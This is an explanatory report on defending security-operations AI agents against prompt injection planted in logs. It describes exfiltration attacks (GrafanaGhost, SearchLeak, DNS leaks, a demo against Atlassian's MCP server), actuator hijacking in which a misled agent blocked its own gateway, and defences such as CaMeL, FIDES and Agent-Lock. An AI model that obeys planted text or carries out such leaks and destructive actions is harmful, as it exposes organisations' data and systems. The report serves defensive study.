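An attacker who can steer the model's answer may be able to use it to send data out. Google stopped Gemini Cloud Assist from displaying clickable links in log summaries for a related reason. Images are riskier than links because a browser may load them without a click. If the model writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes a stolen token, the browser sends the token to that server when it requests the image.

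Noma Security reported an attack of this kind, GrafanaGhost, on the AI assistant in Grafana, a tool that displays logs and performance data. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* explains that Grafana tried to block images from outside addresses, but its check wrongly treated one form of address as safe. A particular keyword also kept the model from refusing.

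Noma says the attack ran without any action by the user. Grafana fixed the image flaw but disputes that claim, saying the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant warned about them. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* quotes an outside security executive who was unsure how well the attack would work against a well-secured installation.

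Filtering the model's answer may come too late to stop a leak. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise in which the browser requested an image before the filter had cleaned the answer. The browser's rules allowed requests only to approved sites, but one of them was Bing, which fetched the attacker's address. Showing the model's answers as plain text avoids both problems.

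Data can also leave the organisation through tickets. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server in which an outsider submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee asks the assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant copies internal data into it, where the outsider can read it. A SOC agent should therefore write only to internal comments, and a person should approve anything that a customer or supplier will see.

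Agents that can run code or search the web have more ways to send data out. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* reports that code in an AWS sandbox could do this through DNS lookups. The code puts the data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs that domain's name server receives it. Blocking ordinary web traffic doesn't stop this, so the network rules have to cover DNS as well.

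Even a legitimate web search discloses some information. *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console*, by Jacobs, describes how website owners found whole ChatGPT prompts in their Google search reports in September 2025. OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that affected a small number of searches. Searches may also come under different terms from the prompt itself. For example, Microsoft applies separate data-handling rules to searches that Copilot Chat sends to Bing. If a SOC's agent needs outside information, a lookup tool that accepts only an address or a file's fingerprint is safer than one that accepts any sentence.

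### Redaction and keyed pseudonyms

The best protection at all four boundaries is to leave sensitive values out of the prompt. Passwords and access tokens are the easiest to remove, because software can replace them with a fixed label such as "access token removed". Addresses and usernames are harder, because if every address became "address removed", the model couldn't tell whether two events came from the same machine.

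A keyed pseudonym solves this. Software combines the address with a secret key, using a standard method such as HMAC, and gives the model the resulting token. The same address and key always produce the same token, but nobody can practically recover the address without the key. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers in an agent's audit records, and the method works equally well for prompts.

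Suppose seven minutes after the blocked request to the online shop, somebody signs in to a staff account from the same address and then connects to two internal servers. The tokens below are invented.

| Time | Event | Address in the log | Token the model sees | Facts added by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Firewall blocks a database attack | 203.0.113.24 | ip-7c41e09b2d5f | Outside address, Netherlands |
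| 14:09 | Sign-in to a staff account | 203.0.113.24 | ip-7c41e09b2d5f | Outside address, Netherlands |
| 14:15 | The account connects to a server | 10.20.4.17 | ip-e08a63f1b7c2 | Internal, payments network |
| 14:21 | The account connects to another server | 10.20.4.31 | ip-15d9b84c6ea0 | Internal, payments network |

The model can link the first two events and report that the attacker's address was also used to sign in to a staff account. It can ask for other events with the same token, and the query tool translates the token into the real address. When the analyst opens the report, other software replaces the tokens with the real addresses.

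The tokens alone would hide important facts. The two servers have neighbouring addresses, which suggests that the intruder is moving around one part of the network, but their tokens look unrelated. The model also couldn't tell an outside address from an internal one. So ordinary code has to work out these facts from the original address and supply them separately. Each added fact reveals a little about the original address, and if the payments network had only one server, the network's label would identify that server.

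A plain hash, which uses no key, offers little protection. It turns each address into a fixed code that nobody can reverse directly, but anyone can calculate the code for every possible address and look for a match. There are only 2^32 possible IPv4 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so trying them all at ten million hashes a second takes about seven minutes. Trying only the internal addresses that begin with 10 takes less than two seconds. Usernames are also easy to guess from a staff list. If the hash uses a secret key, an outsider can't calculate the codes to compare.

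The model must have no access to the key, and each customer should have a different one so that nobody can match tokens between customers. Using a new key for every case would also prevent matching between cases, but the model couldn't recognise an address from last month's attack. Tokens must also be long enough that two addresses are unlikely to share one, because the model would link unrelated events if they did. Four hexadecimal digits give only 65,536 possible tokens, so among 300 addresses there is about an even chance that two will share one. With 12 digits, the chance is about 0.2% even for a million addresses.

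Pseudonyms don't make the data anonymous. Someone who knows they signed in at 14:09 can recognise their own token and follow it through the other records. Free text is harder to mask than a labelled field. Software can search a web address for anything that looks like an email address, but it may miss a password a user typed into the wrong box.

### What does masking cost in accuracy?

Few measurements have been published, and none appear to cover keyed pseudonyms in alert triage. The closest is Pasquini and colleagues' test of AIOpsShield, in which placeholders barely changed how often an agent succeeded.

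With only 36 runs each way, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 20. The test therefore can't show that masking does little harm, even for the simple faults it covered. The harm probably also varies by field. Replacing an address with a consistent token and a few labels should do less harm than hiding a database query whose wording is the evidence.

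A SOC can measure how masking affects a model's verdicts by running the same model on its own closed cases with and without masking, then comparing the verdicts with what the investigators found. It should count missed attacks and false alarms separately, since an overall accuracy figure could hide a rise in missed attacks among many harmless alerts.

### Keeping the original logs

Masked records are poor evidence because they no longer contain what the system recorded. The SOC should keep the originals in a store that the model and its tools can't change, and give the model a masked copy. Each masked record should include the original's ID so that an analyst can open the original and check the model's account against it.

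A hash chain can reveal tampering. Each new record includes a hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old record creates a mismatch with the hash in the next record. Someone with full control of the store could still rewrite the whole chain. To detect that, the SOC can regularly save the latest hash in a separate place that another administrator controls.

The same method can protect records of what the agent read and did. Shah and Kathrotia built software that adds a chained record whenever data enters the prompt, moves into memory or leads to an action. In 120 runs with deliberately introduced faults, it traced the fault to the right step 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. When they removed the information that linked each piece of text to its source, the rate fell to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the software, so real incidents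 may be harder to trace. Each record averaged about 524 bytes and usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

### Protecting the model's transcripts

A transcript of an investigation can contain the analyst's questions, the log entries the model fetched and its conclusions. It may be more useful to an intruder than the original logs, because the model has already picked out the important parts. Developers often treat transcripts as debugging data and let far more people read them than can read the logs. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly while its monitoring system stores the customer's full card details in plain text.

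Companies that relay prompts to models can also leak transcripts. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models, left a storage bucket open to the public. The bucket held more than 144,000 chat logs, some from businesses. The data went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai, and they found no evidence that criminals had copied it.

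Reading a transcript should therefore require at least the same permissions as reading the underlying logs. Bennett explains that Microsoft's general audit log records activity in Security Copilot, while a separate service holds the text of prompts and responses. This lets a SOC give more people access to the activity records than to the text.

Deleting transcripts early reduces what can leak, but investigators may need them months later to learn why an agent acted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a restricted or encrypted store, and only hashes and labels in the everyday audit log. They also advise keeping any text that contributed to a memory for as long as that memory exists, because without it nobody could trace a false memory to its source.

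Transcripts also contain any text the attacker planted. Many SOCs send their tools' audit logs to the SIEM, and if those logs include full prompts, a later search may pass that text to another model. Keeping full transcripts out of the stores that models search prevents this.

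## How can the system be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

Narrow permissions and masked data limit what a misled model can reach, but an attacker can still trick an agent that is allowed to block addresses or disable accounts into doing so. Developers can reduce this danger by separating the part of the system that reads outsiders' text from the part that acts. In tests, the strictest designs stopped nearly every planted instruction, though agents became slower and completed fewer tasks. These designs protect much less against a false explanation of the evidence.

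### Three abilities that should not meet in one agent

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned against the same combination as the SANS and AWS guidance: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. This warning is about theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that damages a system without sending data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third ability to include any change to a system. Until models can reliably refuse planted instructions, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

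- processing untrusted input;
- access to sensitive systems or private data;
- changing systems or communicating with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does.

The email assistant in Meta's example can comply in three ways. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two are hard to apply in a SOC. An agent that read no text from outsiders would miss much of the evidence, as the placeholders in AIOpsShield showed. Masking removes passwords and names from the logs, but masked logs still reveal which machines exist and which attacks succeeded. Because a security agent has to read both untrusted text and sensitive data, the restrictions must fall on its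 ability to change systems or communicate externally.

Tenet's researchers reached the same conclusion from Ghostjacking. They say in IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) that once the same agent can both read a security log and change production systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

Having one agent read the logs and another act on its report could comply with Meta's rule on paper, but it helps only if the attacker's text can't travel from the first agent to the second. In one version of Ghostjacking, Sentry's agent passed the attacker's false fix to a coding agent, which ran it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that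 input to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such agents, all of which give up some of the agent's freedom to take on arbitrary tasks.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

In one of these designs, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns only values from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a single agent reads all the files, instructions hidden in one of them can make it send other files to an attacker. In the safer version, the software starts a separate model for each file, and each model can answer only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but it can't affect the other files or change where the email goes.

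A SOC can treat log records the same way. The reader for the blocked request to the online shop might return an attack type from a list of ten, a severity from one to five and the IDs of the records that support its answer. Ordinary code rejects any answer that doesn't fit, including an ID that wasn't in the reader's input. An attacker who controls the reader completely can still choose the attack type and severity from the allowed values, but can't pass a sentence to the next stage.

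A free-text "reason" field can undo this protection, because it can carry the attacker's instruction to the next model. Developers will want the field because analysts like explanations. If the team keeps it, the software should show it only to people, as plain text, and never put it into another prompt.

If the model reads each record separately, a forged verdict in one record cannot change how it describes the others. But it then misses any pattern that spans several records, such as a blocked attack followed by a successful sign-in, so ordinary code has to find those patterns from provider-derived fields.

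### A planner that never sees the log text

Forms suit routine alerts, but an investigation needs several steps, and something has to choose them. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea into a complete system. Suppose an analyst asks whether the address behind the firewall alert has also signed in to a staff account, and wants a summary sent to the shop's payments team. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

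1. The planner receives the analyst's request and a description of each tool. From these it writes a short program that fetches the alert, searches the sign-in log for the same address, summarises the results and sends the summary to the payments team.
2. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It stores each result in a named variable, and the planner never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs a judgement about some text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader and stores the answer in another variable.
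4. The interpreter records the provenance of every value, meaning the sources it came from. A summary based on the firewall log and the sign-in log carries the labels of both.
5. Before each tool call, a policy check compares the provenance of the arguments with the rules for that tool. A rule might forbid sending data from the sign-in log to anyone who may not read that log.

Planted text can't add a step to this program, because the planner finished it before anything read the text, and it can't change the recipient, which the analyst supplied. It can still change the content of the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in an assistant that emails someone's calendar to their boss, where text planted in the calendar can change the email's body but not its recipient.

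The attacker may also be able to choose between steps that the program already contains. If the planner wrote "close the alert if the reader finds it harmless, otherwise call an analyst", the attacker can get the alert closed with a sentence that convinces the reader it is harmless. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee does not rule it out.

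### CaMeL's protection and its price

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialists. They switched off CaMeL's rules on data, so the tests measured only the separation of planning from reading. Using CaMeL in every agent cut the average success rate of planted instructions from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed 36.1% and 24.6% of the instructions without it. GPT-5.5 followed none even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who rewrote them might have done better.

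In a test on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks with no attack, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data, so this loss may shrink further.

CaMeL makes small models much less useful. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it on 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 on the same models without a defence. But the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4%, and used 93,700 tokens per task, up from 28,000. Some models struggled to write a working program, and one failed in 68% of its runs. A SOC that runs a small model locally would therefore get CaMeL's protection, but its agent would complete fewer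 than half as many tasks.

CaMeL is also slow. In tests for *AttriGuard* (2026), a rival defence, CaMeL took about 165 seconds per task on a Gemini model, compared with 11 seconds undefended, and 105 seconds on a Llama model, compared with 14. That delay would irritate an analyst talking to the system, but it matters less for automatic triage, since a person would take far longer and the software can work on several alerts at once.

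Two other limits are more serious for a SOC. The planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes code to handle results it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description, and a SOC would have to do the same for dozens of log sources. The planner also has to set out every branch of the investigation in advance. An analyst who finds a strange program in a log can decide what to look up next, but a planner that can't read the log can only choose steps that make sense whatever the log contains. The design suits alerts that follow a familiar course much better than an open-ended search for an intruder.

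### When one safe agent instructs another

CaMeL protects one agent, but SOC products increasingly use several. For one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which every agent ran CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The database held a planted instruction to email the same information to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted input from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and sent the extra email. All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL in the larger test used this route. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the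 safety of a multi-agent system if the agents are free to pass results to one another and any of the system's tools returns untrusted data.

Their remedy is to send each request in two parts. One contains instructions for the next planner, and the interpreter blocks any tool output from entering it. The other contains the data, in variables that the next planner can't read. None of the attacks succeeded against this version, and its completion rate on maintenance tasks was only 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. A triage agent that hands its findings to a response agent needs the same division, because an attacker may have written part of any findings passed on as prose.

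### How far have products adopted this?

In May 2026, an article from the security company Sophos in SC Media reported that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, naming Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Later that month, Microsoft released a similar design named FIDES in its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. It carries these labels through each step and checks them before a tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a reader model that has no tools.

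Microsoft still marked FIDES as experimental, and two of its defaults need attention in a SOC. FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a team that connects a new log source without labelling it gets no protection from that source. It also treats everything the agent does as untrusted after untrusted text enters the main model's context. An agent that reads raw logs would reach that state with its first query, and a person would then have to approve every action that has a rule against untrusted content.

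Finer labels could help. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a general prototype scheme for MCP tools that can label a single field within a request or result. This suits log records, where the client address and the user agent need different labels. But GitHub's MCP server labels only whole results, and treats everything in a private repository as trusted. A SOC that applied the same rule to its logs would label them trusted because it owns them, even though strangers wrote much of the text.

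Google has adopted other parts of the approach. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists classifiers, fixed rules on which links the agent may open, and a second model that checks proposed actions, but not a planner isolated from untrusted text. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an open-source Google example in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. The agent's model may agree, but ordinary code outside the model enforces the refund limit. A team can add such a check to an existing agent without redesigning how the agent plans. The next two designs apply this kind of check in the SOC.

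### Agent-Lock

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington's paper from a February 2026 workshop, describes an agent that can already isolate machines and change firewall rules. An attacker could mislead the agent, or it could make a mistake, such as shutting down the server that handles everyone's logins because its processor looked busy. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, treats every action the agent tries to take as a proposal from an untrusted source.

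The agent has to write each proposal as a form with typed fields. In one example, the agent proposes isolating a machine and gives the machine's address, a justification, a risk level and a way to undo the action. It also lists the evidence, with the security tool that supplied it, the ID of the log entry and a confidence score. A program then compares the proposal with the organisation's records, including the importance of each machine, the role of each user and any maintenance in progress. The program allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person.

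Agent-Lock also has action budgets, because a series of actions that are harmless individually can together cause an outage. For instance, if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person makes the next decision. Another rule blocks any series of actions that would cut off the SOC's monitoring or the login service.

Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic incidents, made by putting network data from a public collection of attacks inside invented SIEM records. Twenty were real threats, 15 were odd but harmless events, ten contained planted instructions and five were forged logs that made the organisation's own machines look responsible. Addington ran each incident five times. The baseline was GPT-4 with no checks, and a middle version checked only whether the form was valid.

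| Measure | No checks | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats: correct response carried out | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless events: destructive or incorrect action | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Planted instructions and forged logs: destructive or incorrect action | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The form check alone achieved little, because a harmful action can have a valid form. The full version prevented every violation but lowered the rate of successful responses by four percentage points. It added an average of 54 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible compared with the seconds the model takes to answer.

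These results are good, but the test was small. The 0% rate for planted instructions and forged logs comes from 75 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. But they repeated only 15 incidents, and if the agent reacted to each incident the same way every time, the true rate could be as high as about 22%. The experiment tested only the checks on single proposals, so it doesn't show whether the budgets or the rule about monitoring work.

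Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. Agent-Lock rejects some actions if their evidence comes from a source with a low trust score, such as a user agent. With this check switched off, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. But the baseline, which had no checks, failed in only 22% of the 75 runs, or about 17. Even if all 17 failures were among the 50 runs with planted instructions, the failure rate in those runs would be 34%, far below 80%. Addington may have counted success differently in the two tests, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

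The trust check in the published sample code also has a weakness, because it reads the source of the evidence from a field in the proposal that the model fills in. A model fooled by a planted sentence could name a trusted security tool as the source, either by mistake or by following an instruction in the sentence. The program should instead look up the log entry and check which field the evidence came from.

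### What Agent-Lock's proof depends on

Addington also offers a proof that no allowed action can disrupt the most important machines, which the organisation labels Tier 0. These include the servers that control logins. A fixed rule blocks every disruptive action against a Tier 0 machine. The rule depends only on the type of action and the machine's label, and an attacker who writes log entries can change neither the rule nor the label. The program therefore blocks these actions even if the logs lead the model to propose them.

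The proof assumes that the attacker has tampered with at most one log record per decision, but it would hold even if the attacker had written every record, because the rule doesn't use the logs. This protection is much stronger than a model's resistance to planted text, which can fail when the wording changes.

This protection depends on the labels being correct. If someone records a login server as an ordinary machine, Agent-Lock will let the agent isolate it. Agent-Lock treats a machine missing from the inventory as Tier 0, which is a sensible default but doesn't help when a machine is listed wrongly. Labels can also be out of date. Agent-Lock copies them from the inventory every hour and may use a stored copy for another hour, so a server that has just taken over an important job could keep its old label for almost two hours. The sample proposal identifies its target by network address,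 and many cloud machines change address, so the program could also look up the wrong machine.

The list of disruptive actions also has to be complete. The proof's examples are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules, but the sample code blocks only the first two. Neither includes blocking a network address, which can disconnect an important server as effectively as isolating it. The proof also covers only Tier 0, so the untested budgets would have to stop an attacker who persuades the agent to isolate 200 ordinary laptops.

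Agent-Lock's trust scores could help a patient attacker, because they change with experience. After each incident, the system replaces a source's score *τ* with (1 − *η*)*τ* + *η* if the evidence proved sound, or (1 − *η*)*τ* if it didn't, where *η* is the learning rate. Addington proves that bad outcomes can only shrink the set of allowed actions, but good outcomes can enlarge it. If *η* were 0.1 and the threshold for action 0.9, a source that started at 0.5 would pass after 16 good outcomes in a row. An attacker could send 16 honest-looking probes that each led to a correct response, then put false information in the same field. A fixed ceiling on the score of any client-supplied field would prevent this.

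### Where may an action's target come from?

Attackers can also turn a SOC's defences against it by choosing what those defences target. Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking and demonstrated it on a working detection and response system whose model read the logs and could change the firewall without human approval. The attacker needed no access to the SOC and only had to cause logged activity on a monitored machine. The attack succeeded in three of eight scenarios when the system had no defence against it. In one of the three, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device its traffic passes through.

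Nguyen's defence requires every argument (input value) of a powerful action, such as the address to block, to come from a trusted field that ordinary software extracted from the log. The model may decide that an address needs blocking, but it can't write the address itself. With this defence in place, none of the eight scenarios led to a harmful action.

Eight scenarios with one model in one deployment are very little evidence of how often attacks succeed, as Nguyen acknowledges. Zero successes in eight is compatible with a true rate of up to 37%. The rule itself is a better reason for confidence because it doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the text. A planted sentence that names the payments server isn't a permitted source for an address, whatever its wording.

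CapLite, which Xu and colleagues propose as an alternative to CaMeL, has a similar but stricter rule. It commits to its changes before reading any data, and each value that decides whom or what a change affects must appear in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, less than a fifth of CaMeL's total. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It would also suit a SOC poorly, because an alert that starts an agent at night comes with no user request, and an analyst who asks the agent to block "whoever is attacking the shop" hasn't named an address. CapLite would have to ask a person each time. Nguyen's rule lets the agent take the address from the evidence, as long as it comes from a part that the attacker can't write freely.

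Xu and colleagues also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the policy that ordinary code enforces. These let through between 214 and 676 attacks, while CaMeL let through 20. A SOC should therefore have people write the policy, or use fixed rules to generate it from the tool descriptions, as CapLite does.

All of this relies on accurate provenance. *Conflux* (2026), which presents another design with a formal guarantee, calls this its most contestable assumption. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it should have flagged, because the check relied on a statement about origin inside a tool's output. The fix was to have the software record which call produced each result. When a value's origin is unknown, the safest response is to refuse the action, as the gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance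 Gates* (2026) does.

Even an address that the cloud provider itself recorded can be the wrong one to block. If the online shop puts a content delivery network in front of its firewall, the firewall may record the delivery network's address as every visitor's address, and blocking it would shut out all the customers. The visitor's real address is then in the X-Forwarded-For header, but a client can also fill in that header, so the shop has to configure its software to trust only the part that the delivery network added. An attacker can also send requests through a business partner's connection to get the partner blocked. The policy check therefore needs a list of addresses that no agent may block, and each block should expire automatically.

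### The blocked request, step by step

The shop could combine these ideas in one system for firewall alerts. The record of the blocked request, with its false claim of an approved test in the user agent, would pass through it as follows:

1. Ordinary code splits the record. It marks the time, the action, the rule and the client address, 203.0.113.24, as trusted. It marks the query string, the X-Forwarded-For header, the user agent and the matched text as untrusted.
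2. The planner receives only the type of alert and the names of the fields. It writes a plan to have a reader classify the request, count other blocked requests from the same address and, if both point to an attack, propose a one-hour block.
3. The reader receives the untrusted text and fills in a form with an attack type, a severity and a verdict. It has no tools.
4. Ordinary code does the counting and builds the proposal. It copies the address from the trusted field.
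5. The policy check confirms the address's origin, looks for it on the list of protected addresses and checks that the agent hasn't used up its budget of blocks.
6. The firewall applies the block, or the proposal goes to an analyst.

The attacker can put any text in the user agent, so the useful comparison is between different goals.

| What the planted text tells the model to do | What happens |
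|---|---|
| Run a command or change a DNS record | The reader has no tools, and the plan contains no such step |
| Send customer records to an outside address | The reader can't fetch records, and the form has no room for them |
| Block 198.51.100.7, the address in the X-Forwarded-For header | The policy check refuses an address from an untrusted field |
| Block hundreds of addresses | The agent proposes one block per alert, and the budget limits the total |
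| Report a severe attack | The form accepts it; the count of other requests may contradict it |
| Report an approved, harmless test | The form accepts it, and no block follows |

The design also prevents most of the harmful repairs in AIOpsDoom, which Pasquini and colleagues got agents to choose by supplying a false cause. The model can select only actions from a list written in advance, which wouldn't include using a malicious software source. But if the list included "return to the previous version", a false diagnosis could still trigger a downgrade, so each entry has to be acceptable even when the model chooses it for a bad reason.

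### A false "benign" fits the form

The attack in the last row of the table, getting the model to call a real intrusion benign, matters most to an intruder, and no separation of reading from acting prevents it. Any triage system has to permit "benign" as an answer, and the attacker needs nothing else. Fixed labels alone didn't protect GPT-4o mini from false authority in tests by Pandey and Bhujang. Meta says that its rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's response. CaMeL would record that the verdict came from untrusted text, and a rule against acting on untrusted text could then keep the alert open. But every verdict on a log comes partly from untrusted text, so that rule would stop the system from closing any alert.

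The shop can make the reader harder to fool by asking it narrower questions. A false explanation is less likely to change the answer to "Does the query string contain a database command?" than the answer to "Is this request harmless?" The form could also ask whether the text claims that someone approved the activity. Ordinary code would then search the shop's own schedule for an approved test from 203.0.113.24 at 14:02 on 3 November, find none, and raise the alert's priority because of the false claim. This catches only claims that the shop can check against its records. If the attacker instead blamed a badly written search tool, the code would have nothing to look up.

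A stricter option is to let the reading model's answer raise an alert's priority but never lower it. Planted text could then waste an analyst's time but couldn't hide an intrusion that a rule had already detected. The drawback is serious, because every false alarm would stay in the queue, and dismissing false alarms is much of the reason to use a model.

The shop could close alerts automatically only when trusted facts are enough to justify it, such as when the address belongs to its own scanner and the schedule lists a scan at that time. Fixed rules can handle such cases without a model. When the decision depends on the model's reading of an alert, planted text could change the outcome, so a person has to check at least some of those dismissals.

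## What should people decide, and what should they check?

Separating the part of a system that reads from the part that acts doesn't stop a model from calling a real attack harmless, so people still have to catch some of its mistakes. Security teams disagree about how many of the model's steps a person should approve. Experiments suggest that models save analysts a lot of time, but they also show that analysts accept wrong "benign" verdicts far too often.

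### Approval or speed?

One side wants a person to approve every consequential step, because tests have repeatedly shown that planted text can mislead models. The published evidence also favours caution. Bilal and colleagues found that this evidence is fairly strong for assistants that only read data, but much less complete for agents that change systems.

Opponents of requiring human approval argue that waiting for it gives up the speed that justifies using an agent, and that leaving an alert in a queue isn't safe either. According to the SANS Institute, two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. A fallible model would often be the only review those alerts get.

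A person cannot approve every step. If a triage agent ran 30 queries on each of 100 daily alerts, and a person took 20 seconds to approve each query, the approvals would take almost 17 hours a day. The guidance from SANS and AWS therefore divides actions by their impact. As Help Net Security reports, high-impact actions go to a person no matter how confident the model is, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. Ignoring the model's confidence makes sense for high-impact actions, because planted text can raise it.

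Closing an alert fits this division badly, because it is easy to reverse but only if somebody notices the mistake.

### How much time and accuracy does a model add?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, tested 148 participants on two simulated alerts, one about public access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. Some investigated by hand and others used Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation tool. *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that on the storage alert, Dropzone users were right 97% of the time, compared with 68% for the manual group, and were 45% faster. On the login alert, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 63%, and were 61% faster.

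The manual group's answers covered 29% fewer of the expected steps on the second alert than on the first, and the Dropzone group's covered 16% fewer. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder. The Alliance's announcement, *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025), presents the report as a joint publication with Dropzone, which had an interest in the result.

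*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a more informative experiment, run for Microsoft on its own phishing triage agent. Each of 167 professional analysts, randomly assigned to one of three groups, judged 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. The control group saw the emails in random order. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious first. The third group got the same order as the second but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

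Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it classifies as harmless, which is how the product works. With more malicious emails and an agent that was 80% accurate, the figure was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from sparing analysts the harmless emails, and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain therefore depends on dismissing emails before a person sees them, which is the step that planted text can exploit.

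Savings in ordinary work are probably smaller. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, put a read-only assistant into a university SOC and studied 108 real tickets. The three analysts who used it most estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 by hand, but another took a median of 20.6 minutes, which was no clear improvement. US government agencies, not a vendor, funded the study. However, the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and the study did not independently check their verdicts.

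### Can models investigate by themselves?

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5 without an analyst. The model correctly classified 98% of the alerts in one dataset. In another, it recognised all the false alarms but only four of the five real attacks. The test supplied the network traffic recorded for each alert, so the model didn't have to find the evidence.

Models do worse when they have to search. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud and collected the logs in 57 tables. They had language models generate questions that require following evidence through those tables, and used 589 of the questions for testing. A model earned 1 point for a correct final answer and could earn partial credit for finding an intermediate step if its answer was wrong. The best model, Claude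 Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. That model is a year old, so its score is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well agents triage alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Each investigation started from one alert, and the agent had to search for the rest of the evidence. The five agent designs ranged from a single quick look to repeated self-review, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, even without planted text to mislead it.

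### Why can a human check fail?

Bono's trial also measured what analysts did when the agent was wrong. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. The table compares analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with the control group, which judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| The agent's verdict | Measure | Saw the verdict | Control group |
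|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Analyst judged correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "benign" | Analyst judged correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious" | Analyst judged wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "benign" | Analyst judged wrongly | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "malicious" verdict from the agent made little difference, but a wrong "benign" one nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. Agreeing was partly reasonable, because Bono had told this group of analysts that 95% of the agent's "benign" verdicts were correct. An attacker who can plant text benefits when analysts have good reason to trust the agent.

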